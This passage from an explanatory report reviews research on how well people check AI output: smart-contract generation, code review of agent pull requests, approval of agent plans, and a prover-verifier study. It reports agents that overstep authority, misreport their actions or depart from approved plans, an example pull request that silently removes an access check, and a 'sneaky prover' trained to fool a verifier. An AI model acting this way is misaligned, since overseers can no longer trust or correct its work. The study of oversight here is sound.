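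Human experts' contracts scored 8.29 points lower than the AI's, partly because the experts merged functions and used more compact designs, while the AI followed the description word for word. The experts' code averaged 85 lines, whereas the AI was instructed to aim for 150 to 400. The scoring therefore penalised some of the simplification that a human reader might want.

Wijayakoon, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Legal Compliance Evaluation of Smart Contracts Generated by Large Language Models*, checked the code against the legal contract itself. They gave four models five legal contracts and worked with two lawyers to map every sequence of events each contract allowed. In a delivery contract, for example, one sequence might be that the customer orders, the driver is late and the customer pays less. They then calculated the share of these sequences that the code reproduced.

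| Legal contract | Duties | Powers | Possible sequences | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping | 3 | 0 | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| Pizza delivery | 3 | 2 | 3 | 67% | 33% |
| Meat sale | 3 | 3 | 12 | 24% | 24% |
| Digital currency terms | 0 | 7 | 12 | 50% | 0% |
| Energy trading | 3 | 3 | 24 | 4% | 0% |

The meat and energy contracts have the same number of duties and powers, but the energy contract allows twice as many sequences, and the models did much worse on it. With only five contracts, this could be a coincidence, but it suggests that much of the difficulty comes from how the clauses interact, which a limit on the number of clauses would not address.

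Three of the four models scored zero on the digital currency because they left out the issuer's legal power to pause the whole system. Every sequence on the lawyers' map ended with a pause, so none of these models' sequences counted as a match, even where the earlier steps were right. This scoring is harsh, but the omission mattered because in an emergency the issuer couldn't have stopped transfers it had a legal right to stop.

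The models in both studies are old, and current ones would surely score higher, so the results are better evidence of where errors appear than of how common they are now.

### Does precision need complexity?

People usually defend long contracts by saying that precision requires them. The renewal clause from the earlier readability discussion is a useful test of this claim. The original requires the customer to deliver written notice "within the notice window", while the plain version says "write to us in the notice window".

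The two versions don't mean quite the same thing. Suppose the owner posts her letter on the last day of the window and it arrives a day later. Under the original, she is probably too late, because she had to deliver the notice in time. Under the plain version, she can argue that she wrote to the company in time, which is all it required. A rewrite that seemed only to improve the style may have changed whether she has to pay for three more years.

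But a careful drafter can keep the original meaning in plain words. "We must receive your letter before the window closes" is precise and easy to read, and it restores the one fact the rewrite lost, that the letter has to arrive in time. This fits the finding of Martínez and colleagues that much of the difficulty comes from the writing.

Other features can't go without changing what the parties agreed:

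- Powers, such as the currency issuer's right to pause transfers or a leasing company's right to take back the oven.
- Conditions and exceptions, such as free repairs unless the customer caused the damage.
- Amounts and deadlines, including what counts as meeting a deadline.
- The order of events, such as a rule that the customer must pay what is due before giving notice.

A drafter can describe each of these plainly, but the contract would still have ten exceptions. A complexity limit that allowed only five would force the company to offer a different deal. That might help the bakery, since the renewal clause could be the easiest to drop. But it might raise the price for an insurance customer, because an insurer that can't exclude a rare and expensive risk has to charge everyone for it.

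Cutting words can also make a contract harder to check. "We will repair the oven within a reasonable time" is short and plain, but the owner can't tell whether three days without an oven breaks the promise. "We will repair the oven within two working days, or take 5% off that month's payment for each extra day" is longer and contains a condition and a calculation, but she can check it with a calendar.

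## Human review of AI-written code

Most software teams require a second person to check a code change before it joins the main program, whereas nobody has to read a lease before signing it. Code review is therefore the closest common practice to a rule that people must check AI output. Review tools also keep records, so researchers can measure how well review has continued to work as AI writes more of the code.

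### What happens in a code review

When the clinic's agent submits its pull request, the review tool lists the changed files, usually in alphabetical order, and shows the changes in each. The developer reads the changes, comments on particular lines, and asks for corrections or approves the request. After approval, somebody merges it into the main program.

Teams use review to find errors, keep code tidy and make sure that more than one person knows how each part works. Finding errors may be a smaller part of review than outsiders assume. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (Kudrjavets and Rastogi, 2023) cites Microsoft data in which only about 15% of reviewers' comments pointed to a possible defect. Developers still value review, including more than 90% of those who answered the paper's survey.

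Projects asked for small changes long before coding agents existed. A reviewer has to keep the purpose of a change and the contents of several files in mind at once, which is easier with 20 lines than with 2,000. Google advises its engineers that 100 lines is usually reasonable and 1,000 usually too large. The Linux kernel project limits changes in its stable releases to 100 lines. The median developer in the survey would accept up to 800.

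Expectations about speed also vary. Reviewers at large companies normally respond within 24 hours, while Linux contributors may wait more than a week at busy times. Kudrjavets and Rastogi collected all these figures, which are conventions or opinions. None measures how many errors reviewers miss in changes of different sizes.

### Whether smaller changes help reviewers

*The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) tested whether splitting up a change helps reviewers. Its 28 participants, who were professional developers and graduate students, reviewed about 100 lines of changes to a simple computer game. The changes gave one enemy new behaviour and reorganised code that all the enemies shared. Half of the participants received both changes in one pull request, and the other half received a separate pull request for each. The researchers had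 planted three errors in the code, so each group of 14 had 42 chances to find one.

| | One mixed request | Two separate requests |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Average review time | 14 min 13 s | 13 min 22 s |

Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant. The groups were so small that the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, in either direction, on the number of errors found. More worryingly, the participants found just 37 of a possible 84 errors (44%) in a change that meets Google's advice on size, even though they had practised on the game beforehand and had been instructed to check that the code worked correctly.

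The order of the files can also affect a review. In *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022), 106 developers reviewed five files of about 50 lines each, with one error in the first file and a different error in the last. For some participants, the researchers swapped these two files.

One error left level 2 out of a 10% discount meant for customers at membership levels 2 to 4. The odds that a reviewer found this error were 64% lower when its file came last. Position made no difference for the other error, a missing instruction that made the program charge the wrong shipping cost. The clinic's developer has 70 files to read, and the one with the deleted access check may come near the end only because its name starts with "s".

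A much larger study, *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026), complicates the advice to keep changes small. It analysed 330,343 pull requests that each changed at least two files, from 182 open-source projects. If the next pull request to change a file fixed a bug in it, the study counted the earlier review as having missed a bug.

By this measure, reviewers missed bugs in more than 60% of files when the pull request changed two or three files. The rate was 35.1% for requests with ten files and above 59% for those with 20 or more. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a very small change can lack the context a reviewer needs, while a very large one spreads the reviewer's attention too thinly. The data on comments support the second part of this explanation, since each additional file lowered a given file's odds of receiving a comment by 8.7%. Ten more files would lower those odds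 by about 60%.

The count of missed bugs is crude, however. It relies on words such as "fix" and "error" in the descriptions of changes, and a bug may have entered a file long before the review that is counted as missing it. Small changes may also look bad because developers often repair a troublesome file in a series of small steps, and every step except the last would count as a missed bug. In any case, size explained very little of the variation.

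The study is therefore a poor reason to make changes bigger, but it weakens the case for one universal limit. A five-file cap would have ruled out the ten-file changes that did best, and Rahman and colleagues reject the idea of a single ideal size.

A rule that each pull request should do only one thing fits the evidence better than a cap on files or lines. Di Biase and colleagues reduced false alarms by separating the two purposes, even though both groups read the same code. Under this rule, the clinic's agent could still submit a long change to speed up the search page, but it would need a separate pull request for any change to who can open a record. The rule is harder to enforce than a cap because someone has to decide what counts as one thing.

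### What AI did to reviewers' workload

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, when AI was writing about 90% of them.

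The number of pull requests at the company rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, partly because more people were contributing code. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many requests to handle. The median request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the amount of code per reviewer probably more than doubled.

Humans reviewed a shrinking share of this growing total. The table converts the shares that He and colleagues report into approximate counts, with 100 pull requests in early 2025 as the baseline.

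| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 145 |
| No human review | 11 | 100 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number with no human review grew about ninefold. Over the same period, the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, passing the share reviewed by humans within months of the announcement.

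Code quality did not visibly collapse. The share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier one) fell slightly, although the number of reverts per developer grew. Developers were no more likely to follow a merged AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

These are weak signals because a team reverts a change only after somebody notices a problem. If the clinic merges the change that removes the access check, its revert rate will stay the same until somebody realises that receptionists can open records at another site. He et al. acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

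AI-written changes also seem to take more effort to review. They took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. This is a correlation, and AI-written changes may be more complicated in ways that size doesn't capture. The company was also unusually keen on AI and didn't limit its developers' spending on it, so a more cautious firm might see smaller increases in both output and review work.

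*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests (proposed code changes) that AI agents had submitted to popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. It found no recorded review for 61% of them. Another 23% had reviews only from AI agents, and the remaining 16% had visible human involvement.

People may still have reviewed some of the 61%, because the figure includes every pull request without a comment. A maintainer, someone responsible for a project's code, can read each line and approve the change without writing anything. If He and colleagues had also excluded silent approvals, their figure for human review in April 2026 would have been 21% instead of 68%. The person who gave the agent its task may also have checked the result before submitting it.

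In projects that had pull requests from both AI agents and humans, people were visibly involved in reviewing 30.1% of those from agents and 30.8% of those from humans. Open-source developers evidently leave few written traces of review, whoever wrote the code.

About a quarter of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with less than 2% on human-written ones. A person who gives such an instruction has looked at part of the change but may not have read the rest. Even the comments that Duma and colleagues classed as human review include brief ones like "looks good to me", so their figures don't measure how carefully people read the code, whether or not they left a comment.

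### How well people understand code they did not write

A reviewer who has time to read the code must still understand it. In the past, at least the author of a change understood it, because writing the code required working out what each line should do. A developer who asks an AI system for the code can skip much of that work.

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested how AI assistance affects comprehension among 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant got three small programming tasks. They wrote the code for one themselves, used an AI chatbot for another, and only read the description of the third. They didn't know they would be tested afterward.

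The researchers then planted errors in the code, for example by changing a plus to a minus, and asked the participants to find them. The code for the third task was new to the participants.

| Code | Errors found | Average time | Share of markings that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 2.4% |
| Written with AI | 80% | 2 min 33 s | 3.4% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 12.7% |

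When checking code they had written alone, participants found 11% more errors (a gap of 8.5 percentage points) and worked 20% faster than when checking code they had produced with AI. The difference was narrowly statistically significant on a measure that combined speed and accuracy (p = 0.043).

The gap widens when a reader has to find every error. If the chance of finding each error were independent of the others, a reader who catches 88.5% of errors would find all four errors in a piece of code about 61% of the time. The chance would be 41% at the detection rate for AI-assisted code and 20% at the rate for unfamiliar code.

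Using AI still saved time overall. Participants needed about 25 minutes to write a program alone and 14.5 minutes with the chatbot, while the later search for errors took only 30 seconds longer. The ten minutes saved may outweigh the missed errors in a small program that nobody will need to change, but the errors matter more in code that protects patient records.

Participants who copied most of the chatbot's code and pasted in the task description, instead of writing their own prompts, took longer to find each error. Ten said they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one described being done once the tests passed.

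There are several reasons not to apply these numbers directly to the clinic. Each task involved a single method (a short, self-contained piece of a program), while the clinic's pull request changes 70 files. The chatbot was Qwen3-32B, an older and fairly small model that the researchers ran on their own computers with its reasoning mode turned off. Oertel and colleagues point out that a better model could either improve or reduce developers' understanding. Its code might be closer to what the developer expects, but the developer would also have less reason to step in and learn how the code works.

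Part of the advantage came from memory. Participants said they spotted 59% of the errors they found in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% for AI-assisted code. That advantage would presumably shrink over months, so a same-day experiment may overstate how much better people know their own code in the long run.

The experiment also didn't include coding agents, which do more of the work than a chatbot. Oertel and colleagues cite a study by Balepur and colleagues in which students who built a website with an agent did substantially worse on questions about their own code than those who used a chatbot. The clinic's developer wrote none of the 3,000 lines, so reviewing them is probably more like reading unfamiliar code than AI-assisted code. The experiment's participants missed a third of the errors in unfamiliar code, even when it was a single method.

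### Whether agents' code is harder to maintain

Some problems appear only when somebody later tries to fix or extend the code. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, compared 4,027 human-written pull requests with the 33,596 agent-written ones that Duma and colleagues studied. All of them dated from December 2024 to July 2025. Kraishan then checked how many of the merged changes developers had reverted within 90 days.

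| Author | Pull requests | Median lines changed | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 63 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 495 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 96 | 11.4% |
| Humans | 4,027 | 52 | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 76 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 61 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed significantly from humans, in opposite directions. Kraishan also searched the code for patterns that often cause security problems, such as a password written directly into the program. These appeared in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of humans'. Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, but its changes were far longer, which left more room for such patterns. No agent's code needed more follow-up work per changed line than human code did.

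On several of these measures, the agents differed more from one another than from people. A limit that applied to all AI-written code would therefore treat very different products alike. But the tasks were not assigned at random, and Codex may have received easier ones. All five products have also changed a great deal since July 2025, so the ranking is out of date even if the agents still differ widely.

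The experiment by Patel and colleagues, described earlier with the complexity measures, avoided the problem of unequal tasks. The human and AI versions of the code did the same job, and the agents had to make the same later change to each.

The agents' success rate was on average 4 percentage points lower on AI-written code when the later change was a bug fix, and 8 points lower when it was a refactoring, which reorganises code without altering what it does. In a few combinations of model and task, the agents did as well or better on the AI-written version. Both versions had passed the same tests, so those tests could not have revealed the difference.

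People may have less trouble with AI-written code than agents do. He and colleagues cite *Echoes of AI* (Borg et al., 2026), an experiment that found no penalty when developers extended code that others had written with AI help. But a human co-wrote that code and may have removed the kind of problem that an agent working alone leaves behind.

Maintainers may also refuse a change that passes its tests. Four active maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes by AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, without knowing who had written them. They would have refused roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistency in their own decisions. They refused some changes for poor style and others for breaking existing code or failing to solve the problem.

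The adjustment was necessary because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47 human-written changes they reviewed, even though the projects had already merged all of them. The comparison disadvantaged the AI models because they could not revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor normally would. Newer models might also do better.

### Safeguard or bottleneck

The maintainers' refusals are good evidence that human review catches problems that tests miss. If the three projects had merged every AI-written change that passed the tests, they would have accepted about twice as many, including some that didn't work.

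But a single review is unreliable. The same maintainers turned down almost a third of the changes their projects had once accepted, and the reviewers of the computer game missed more than half of the planted errors. In Kraishan's data, only 5% of Codex's pull requests had a recorded review, the lowest share of any agent, yet Codex also had the lowest revert rate. Copilot had the highest share, at 51%, and a revert rate close to that of humans. Easier tasks could explain both of Codex's figures, but these results are not evidence that more review led to fewer reverts.

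The company that doubled its output is the hardest case to interpret. Its human reviews became less frequent and less thorough, but its revert rate didn't rise. Perhaps the reviewers had never caught much, so little was lost when they read less closely. Or perhaps errors they would once have caught are now in the program, unnoticed. The revert rate fits both explanations. The company could learn more by planting errors in some pull requests, as the clinic could, and comparing the catch rate of overloaded reviewers with that of reviewers with enough time.

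Reading code helps a team understand its own system as well as catch errors. Storey's student team stalled because none of its members could explain their system, and a team that reads its agents' changes is less likely to get stuck this way. Counts of reverts don't measure this benefit, and approving a change after a quick glance provides almost none of it.

Human review therefore seems worth keeping, but too weak to be the only protection, and teams waste much of it when they spread it evenly. Suppose the clinic's developer has ten hours a month to review 60 pull requests. Ten minutes each is far too little for a change of 3,000 lines. If six requests affect patient records, the developer could spend an hour on each of those and a little over four minutes on each of the rest. He et al. similarly recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can go in without human review, and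 keep track of the code that people no longer read.

The clinic's developer doesn't have enough time to review all the agent's code properly, so the clinic could limit how much the agent submits each month to what the developer can. This would give up some of the agent's speed. Capping the size of each pull request wouldn't solve the problem, because the agent could submit the same amount of code in more pieces.

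Sorting by risk works only if the clinic can tell which changes are risky. The agent said its pull request made the search page faster, so anyone sorting requests by their descriptions would have given it four minutes of review. The clinic would have to sort requests by the files they change and move any that alter the access rules to the front of the queue.

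## Human approval of plans written by AI agents

People review code after an agent has done the work, but they review a plan beforehand, when fixing a mistake means editing a few lines of text. The charity's office manager would need only seconds to move the step that deletes the old database, but a day later the donor records might be gone. Plan approval can therefore catch mistakes with very little effort, provided that people notice them.

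### From plan to approval

Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, has a planning mode in which it can't edit files until a person accepts its plan. Anthropic's training material includes a sample plan, less than a page long, for a web page where customers look up their claims. It lists the files to change, the order of work, one risk (another system accepts only 50 requests a second) and the tests that will show the web page works. The software logs the plan and the name of the person who accepted it. JetBrains' *Plan Mode* describes a similar document for the agent Junie that also gives the reasons for the main decisions.

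The way a person approves a plan affects what they are agreeing to. According to The Prompt Shelf, an independent guide to Claude Code, the user can choose to review each edit, accept edits in advance or let the agent carry out the plan in auto mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that in auto mode, a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in the user's place. Depending on the mode, the charity's manager could approve the same 140 steps and either get a question before step 96 or hear nothing until the end.

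Those later questions may not protect her much. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved some type of action, such as running a command, without looking closely. Among less careful reviewers it was 67%, which wasn't significantly different. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% against 43%). These are self-reports, but they suggest that neither reviewing code carefully nor knowing about the dangers makes people read approval requests closely.

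### What sets a plan apart

A lease can bind the bakery for years, and thousands of customers may sign the same text, so it is worth paying a lawyer to read it closely. But the charity will use its plan only once, perhaps for an afternoon, and nobody else will read it and warn the manager about step 96.

She also can't test the plan the way the clinic tests code. Running it on a copy of the database would catch some errors but wouldn't show how donors react to an email sent to all of them. Mitchell and colleagues add that agents choose their steps as they go, so nobody can list every possible sequence in advance, and thorough testing costs more than most organisations can afford.

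An agent may not follow the plan a human approved. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers put effort into planning with an agent because changing a design is easier than changing code later. That effort is partly wasted if the agent departs from the plan. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts and found 4,367 that described at least one case where an agent handled a task in a way its user hadn't expected. Some agents had overstepped their authority, and others had misreported what they did. People post about memorable failures, so the count can't be used to estimate how often agents stray. In a follow-up study, 73 experienced users rated the most severe kinds of failure as the hardest to notice.

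In *From Plan to Action* (2026), Liu, Dehghan and colleagues analysed 21,120 runs of a coding agent and found that reminding the agent of the plan at intervals reduced plan violations and improved results. A poor plan led to worse results than no plan, so making an agent follow a plan more closely is useful only if somebody has caught the plan's mistakes.

Measures of obedience can also mislead an approver. The scoring instructions in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) measure an agent against its latest plan if it openly revises the original. That is a reasonable way to study agents, but the charity's manager approved the first version. An agent that openly rewrote steps 90 to 112 halfway through could get a perfect score while following steps she never saw.

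### Trust in flawed plans

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people an AI assistant for six simulated errands, such as exchanging currency, repaying a credit card and arranging a trip to Japan. Three of the assistant's six plans were flawed. One group could edit the plans, another could correct each action during execution, a third could do both and a fourth could do neither. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right result.

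Based on the published averages, the 127 people who couldn't edit plans had 87% trust in both the sound plans and the flawed ones, so their answers couldn't be used to tell which plans were flawed.

That comparison is a little unfair, because the flawed credit card plan still produced the right result 78% of the time when nobody intervened. The currency plan is better evidence. That plan put two exchanges into one step, but the assistant could perform only one action per step, so it skipped an exchange. When the plan was not edited, the errand failed every time, yet about 84% of these participants trusted the plan.

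Letting participants edit the currency plan raised the success rate to only 10% to 13%, even though a tutorial had explained the rule about one action per step. Participants also damaged plans that were already correct. In an alarm-setting task, the success rate was 89% to 95% without editing and 75% to 82% with it.

Correcting the assistant's actions as it carried out the plan was more useful on the Japan trip errand, where the plan was sound but the assistant often picked an itinerary that broke the customer's instructions. About 22% of people who could correct its actions got the right result, compared with about 5% of those who couldn't. Across all six errands, 235 of the 717 attempts that started from a fully correct plan still ended with the wrong result.

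The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models. A modern agent would surely make fewer mistakes, but people might still miss the rest, since mistakes may be harder to spot in an otherwise excellent plan.

One possible remedy is to make people think about a plan before they accept it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) showed 214 people AI-written plans for writing tasks and the resulting drafts. Three of the five plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or needless steps. Some participants had to say what the AI had assumed at one step, some had to consider what would happen if a key step failed, some did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

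In the raw results, people who answered the question about assumptions judged the plans most accurately and were least likely to accept a flawed one. Their accuracy was significantly higher than the "what if" group's, but not significantly higher than the control group's. After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, however, their odds of an accurate judgement were 55% lower than the control group's. Ghosh and colleagues recommend the question about assumptions, but the two analyses conflict, so it is too early to require it.

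### Clearer displays and false confidence

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people check the record of an agent's steps. They used Magentic-UI, a system whose agent browses the web, lets users edit its plan and asks before doing anything irreversible. Each of their three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

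One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common reason, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three of the participants noticed. Only two people in the whole study noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. The information was available, but participants found the long record repetitive and tiring to review.

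The second study tried three shorter displays. People caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's process, 52% with a written summary that linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display was used with different tasks, so the ranking is only suggestive. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart showed little besides that process.

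The third study compared the original record with a redesigned version that linked requirements and assumptions to the relevant steps. Each participant judged four answers with each version, and half of the answers were wrong.

| | Original display | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
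| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing an error (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts, which are inferred from the published averages, show that the small gain in accuracy came entirely from fewer false alarms. People caught errors 41 seconds faster but didn't catch any more of them, and they felt surer about the ones they missed. The size of this rise in confidence is very uncertain because there were only 11 missed errors per display. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green check marks beside completed requirements may have contributed to the rise, since a mark appeared whenever the agent had recorded a requirement as met, even if it wasn't.

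These participants were checking finished work. A person approving a plan has even less information, because there is no result yet to compare with the steps.

### Checks that can't find the error

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied why people miss errors even when they try to check. Their 36 participants completed short programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't reveal. Participants knew the tests covered only basic functions. They fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 tasks that had one. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

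Participants did some checking beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 tasks, but they checked a risk specific to the task in only 40. In 35, they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. They recognised the problem in 30 and fixed it in 26. The two other fixes came from less targeted checks.

In one task, the program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. The study covered code, but the difference between repeating a supplied check and devising a new one probably matters for plans too. The charity's manager could learn more by asking what has to be true before step 96, and which earlier step confirms it, than by reading all 140 steps twice.

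Success also seems to make people less careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure is tentative because it comes from only six people. If the pattern holds, a manager who has approved 20 good plans in a row is less likely to catch a flaw in the next one.

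### What a limit on plans would do

None of these studies compared a long and a short version of the same plan, so they can't support any particular limit on length. Short plans aren't necessarily safe, since some people in the writing experiment accepted the flawed plans, which had only six steps.

A cap on steps could even encourage the flaw in the currency plan. The assistant failed because its plan combined two actions into one step, and the correct version was one step longer. An agent limited to 20 steps would have a reason to combine actions, and the person approving the plan would see less of what the agent was going to do. A cap on branches would also discourage useful stopping conditions.

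Rules about what a plan must contain look more promising. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers wanted an agent to check with them before it changed critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. More than half of those who answered a question about what would make them give agents more freedom wanted clear boundaries on the agent, a view of what it was doing or a way to undo its work. A plan can provide some of this by stating its assumptions, which steps are irreversible and when the agent must stop.

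### The charity's plan in two versions

The first version is the full list. The manager would have to find these lines among 140:

```
 12. Count the records in the old database and save the total.
 95. Connect the donation form to the new database.
 96. Delete the old database.
 97. Remove the old login details.
112. Compare the new database with the saved total.
```

The second version fits on a page, with the full list attached:

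```
GOAL
  Move all donor records to the new supplier by Friday.

ASSUMPTIONS
  The old database contains every donor.
  Nobody adds or changes records during the move.

IRREVERSIBLE STEPS
  Step 96:  delete the old database.
            Requires a complete new copy. Check: step 112.
  Step 121: close the old supplier's account.
            Requires saved copies of all invoices. Check: step 118.
  Step 131: email every donor.
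            Requires an up-to-date opt-out list. Check: step 109.

STOP AND ASK IF
  the totals differ by even one record;
  any other step would delete data or contact a donor;
  the work is still unfinished at 6 p.m. on Friday.
```

From the short version, the manager can see that the check at step 112 comes after the deletion at step 96, even if she doesn't understand databases. She may also know that last year's raffle entrants are in a separate spreadsheet, which makes the first assumption false, but nothing in the 140 steps would have prompted her to think of it.

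| What the manager wants to know | Full list | Short version |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent check the copy before deleting the original? | Only if she connects steps 96 and 112 | Yes, from one entry |
| Is every donor in the old database? | The list doesn't raise the question | She can answer from her own knowledge |
| What happens if the totals differ? | The list doesn't say | The agent stops and asks |
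| Do phone numbers go into the right field? | Possibly, if she understands that step | Only from the attached list |
| Has the agent left out an assumption? | No | No |

The last row shows the main weakness of the short version. Step 112 compares only totals, so it would pass a copy with the right number of records and no addresses. A database administrator would probably ask about that, but the manager might be reassured by the tidy list of checks. She could ask a second AI agent what the plan assumes. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes a similar practice, in which some developers use disagreements between agents to find gaps in a plan.

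She also has to trust that the page matches the 140 steps and that the agent will follow them. The charity can reduce this risk by withholding the agent's permission to delete the database, close the account or send the email until she approves that particular action. She would then decide on each action just before it happens, with the result of step 112 in front of her. She would also be less likely to click "yes" out of habit with three requests than with 140.

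Some choices come up only after work has started. The agent might find 300 records without an email address and decide to drop them. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether AI monitors can spot consequential choices like this and point the user to the evidence. Organising the evidence by what the agent had done usually helped, but even the best monitors missed many of these choices. So the plan still needs a general instruction, such as "stop before leaving out any record".

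Nobody has yet shown that people catch more errors with a page like this. The charity's software supplier could test this by planting an ordering mistake in a plan, then giving the full list to one group of office managers and the short version to another. If 45% caught the mistake in the full list and 65% in the short version, the supplier would need about 95 managers in each group for a good chance of confirming the difference. It should also ask the managers how confident they were, because a page that made them more confident without helping them catch more mistakes would be worse than the list.

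## What it costs to make AI output easy to check

The charity's agent could write its one-page summary in seconds because it had already worked out the 140 steps. Requiring readable output has bigger drawbacks when it changes the work itself. A coding agent limited to code the clinic's developer can follow might have to give up a faster search method, and a model trained to explain every answer clearly might get fewer answers right. Researchers have measured this loss in a few small settings, where it ranged from almost nothing to more than half of a model's correct answers.

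### A game between provers and a verifier

The best-known measurements come from *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study. Legibility here means how easily a less capable checker can tell whether an output is correct. The researchers first trained a language model on school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model became good at the problems, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each question in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

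To keep the solutions readable, the researchers set up a game with three roles. A helpful prover tries to write correct solutions, and a sneaky prover tries to write wrong ones that look right. A verifier, which is a much smaller model, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. One model plays both provers, depending on its instructions. Each round of training works like this:

1. The researchers collect equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from the provers of earlier rounds.
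2. The verifier learns from these to score right solutions above wrong ones.
3. The prover model practises both roles on a separate set of problems. In the helpful role, it earns the most for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role, it earns the most for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
4. The new solutions join the verifier's training material, and both models start again from their original state.

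The version that worked best gave a fixed penalty to any solution the verifier scored below average, even if it was correct. The helpful prover therefore had to write solutions that were clear as well as correct.

In one problem, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. A gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs $50, so they need three gallons and owe $75 each. The sneaky prover wrote that 1,150 divided by 400 is 3.25, rounded up to four gallons and concluded that they owe $100 each. Every other step is correct, so a reader who follows the method without redoing the division will accept the answer.

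The game is meant to produce two properties. The verifier reads a solution *z* to a problem *x* and gives it a score *v*(*x*, *z*) from 0 to 1.

- **Completeness:** for every problem *x*, the helpful prover's solution *h*(*x*) is correct and *v*(*x*, *h*(*x*)) = 1.
- **Soundness:** for every problem *x* and every prover *s* of the same kind, if *s*(*x*) is wrong, then *v*(*x*, *s*(*x*)) = 0.

If the bakery's owner had a verifier for leases, completeness would mean that the leasing company can write a fair lease that the verifier accepts. Soundness would mean that the verifier never accepts an unfair lease, however cleverly the company drafts it. The verifier needs both properties, because it could be sound just by rejecting every lease, or complete just by accepting every lease.

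Kirchner and colleagues proved that an idealised version of the game reaches a stable outcome exactly when both properties hold, but real models only come close. Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed increasingly more training to find a convincing wrong solution, which suggests that the verifier was getting harder to fool. The method worked with verifiers that had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable with a much smaller verifier, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust.

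### What people could check in 45 seconds

The researchers then tested whether solutions written for a small model were also easier for people to check. They collected 15,983 judgments from 75 paid raters, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution. Half the solutions were correct. No rater worked for more than four hours, to limit fatigue and practice effects.

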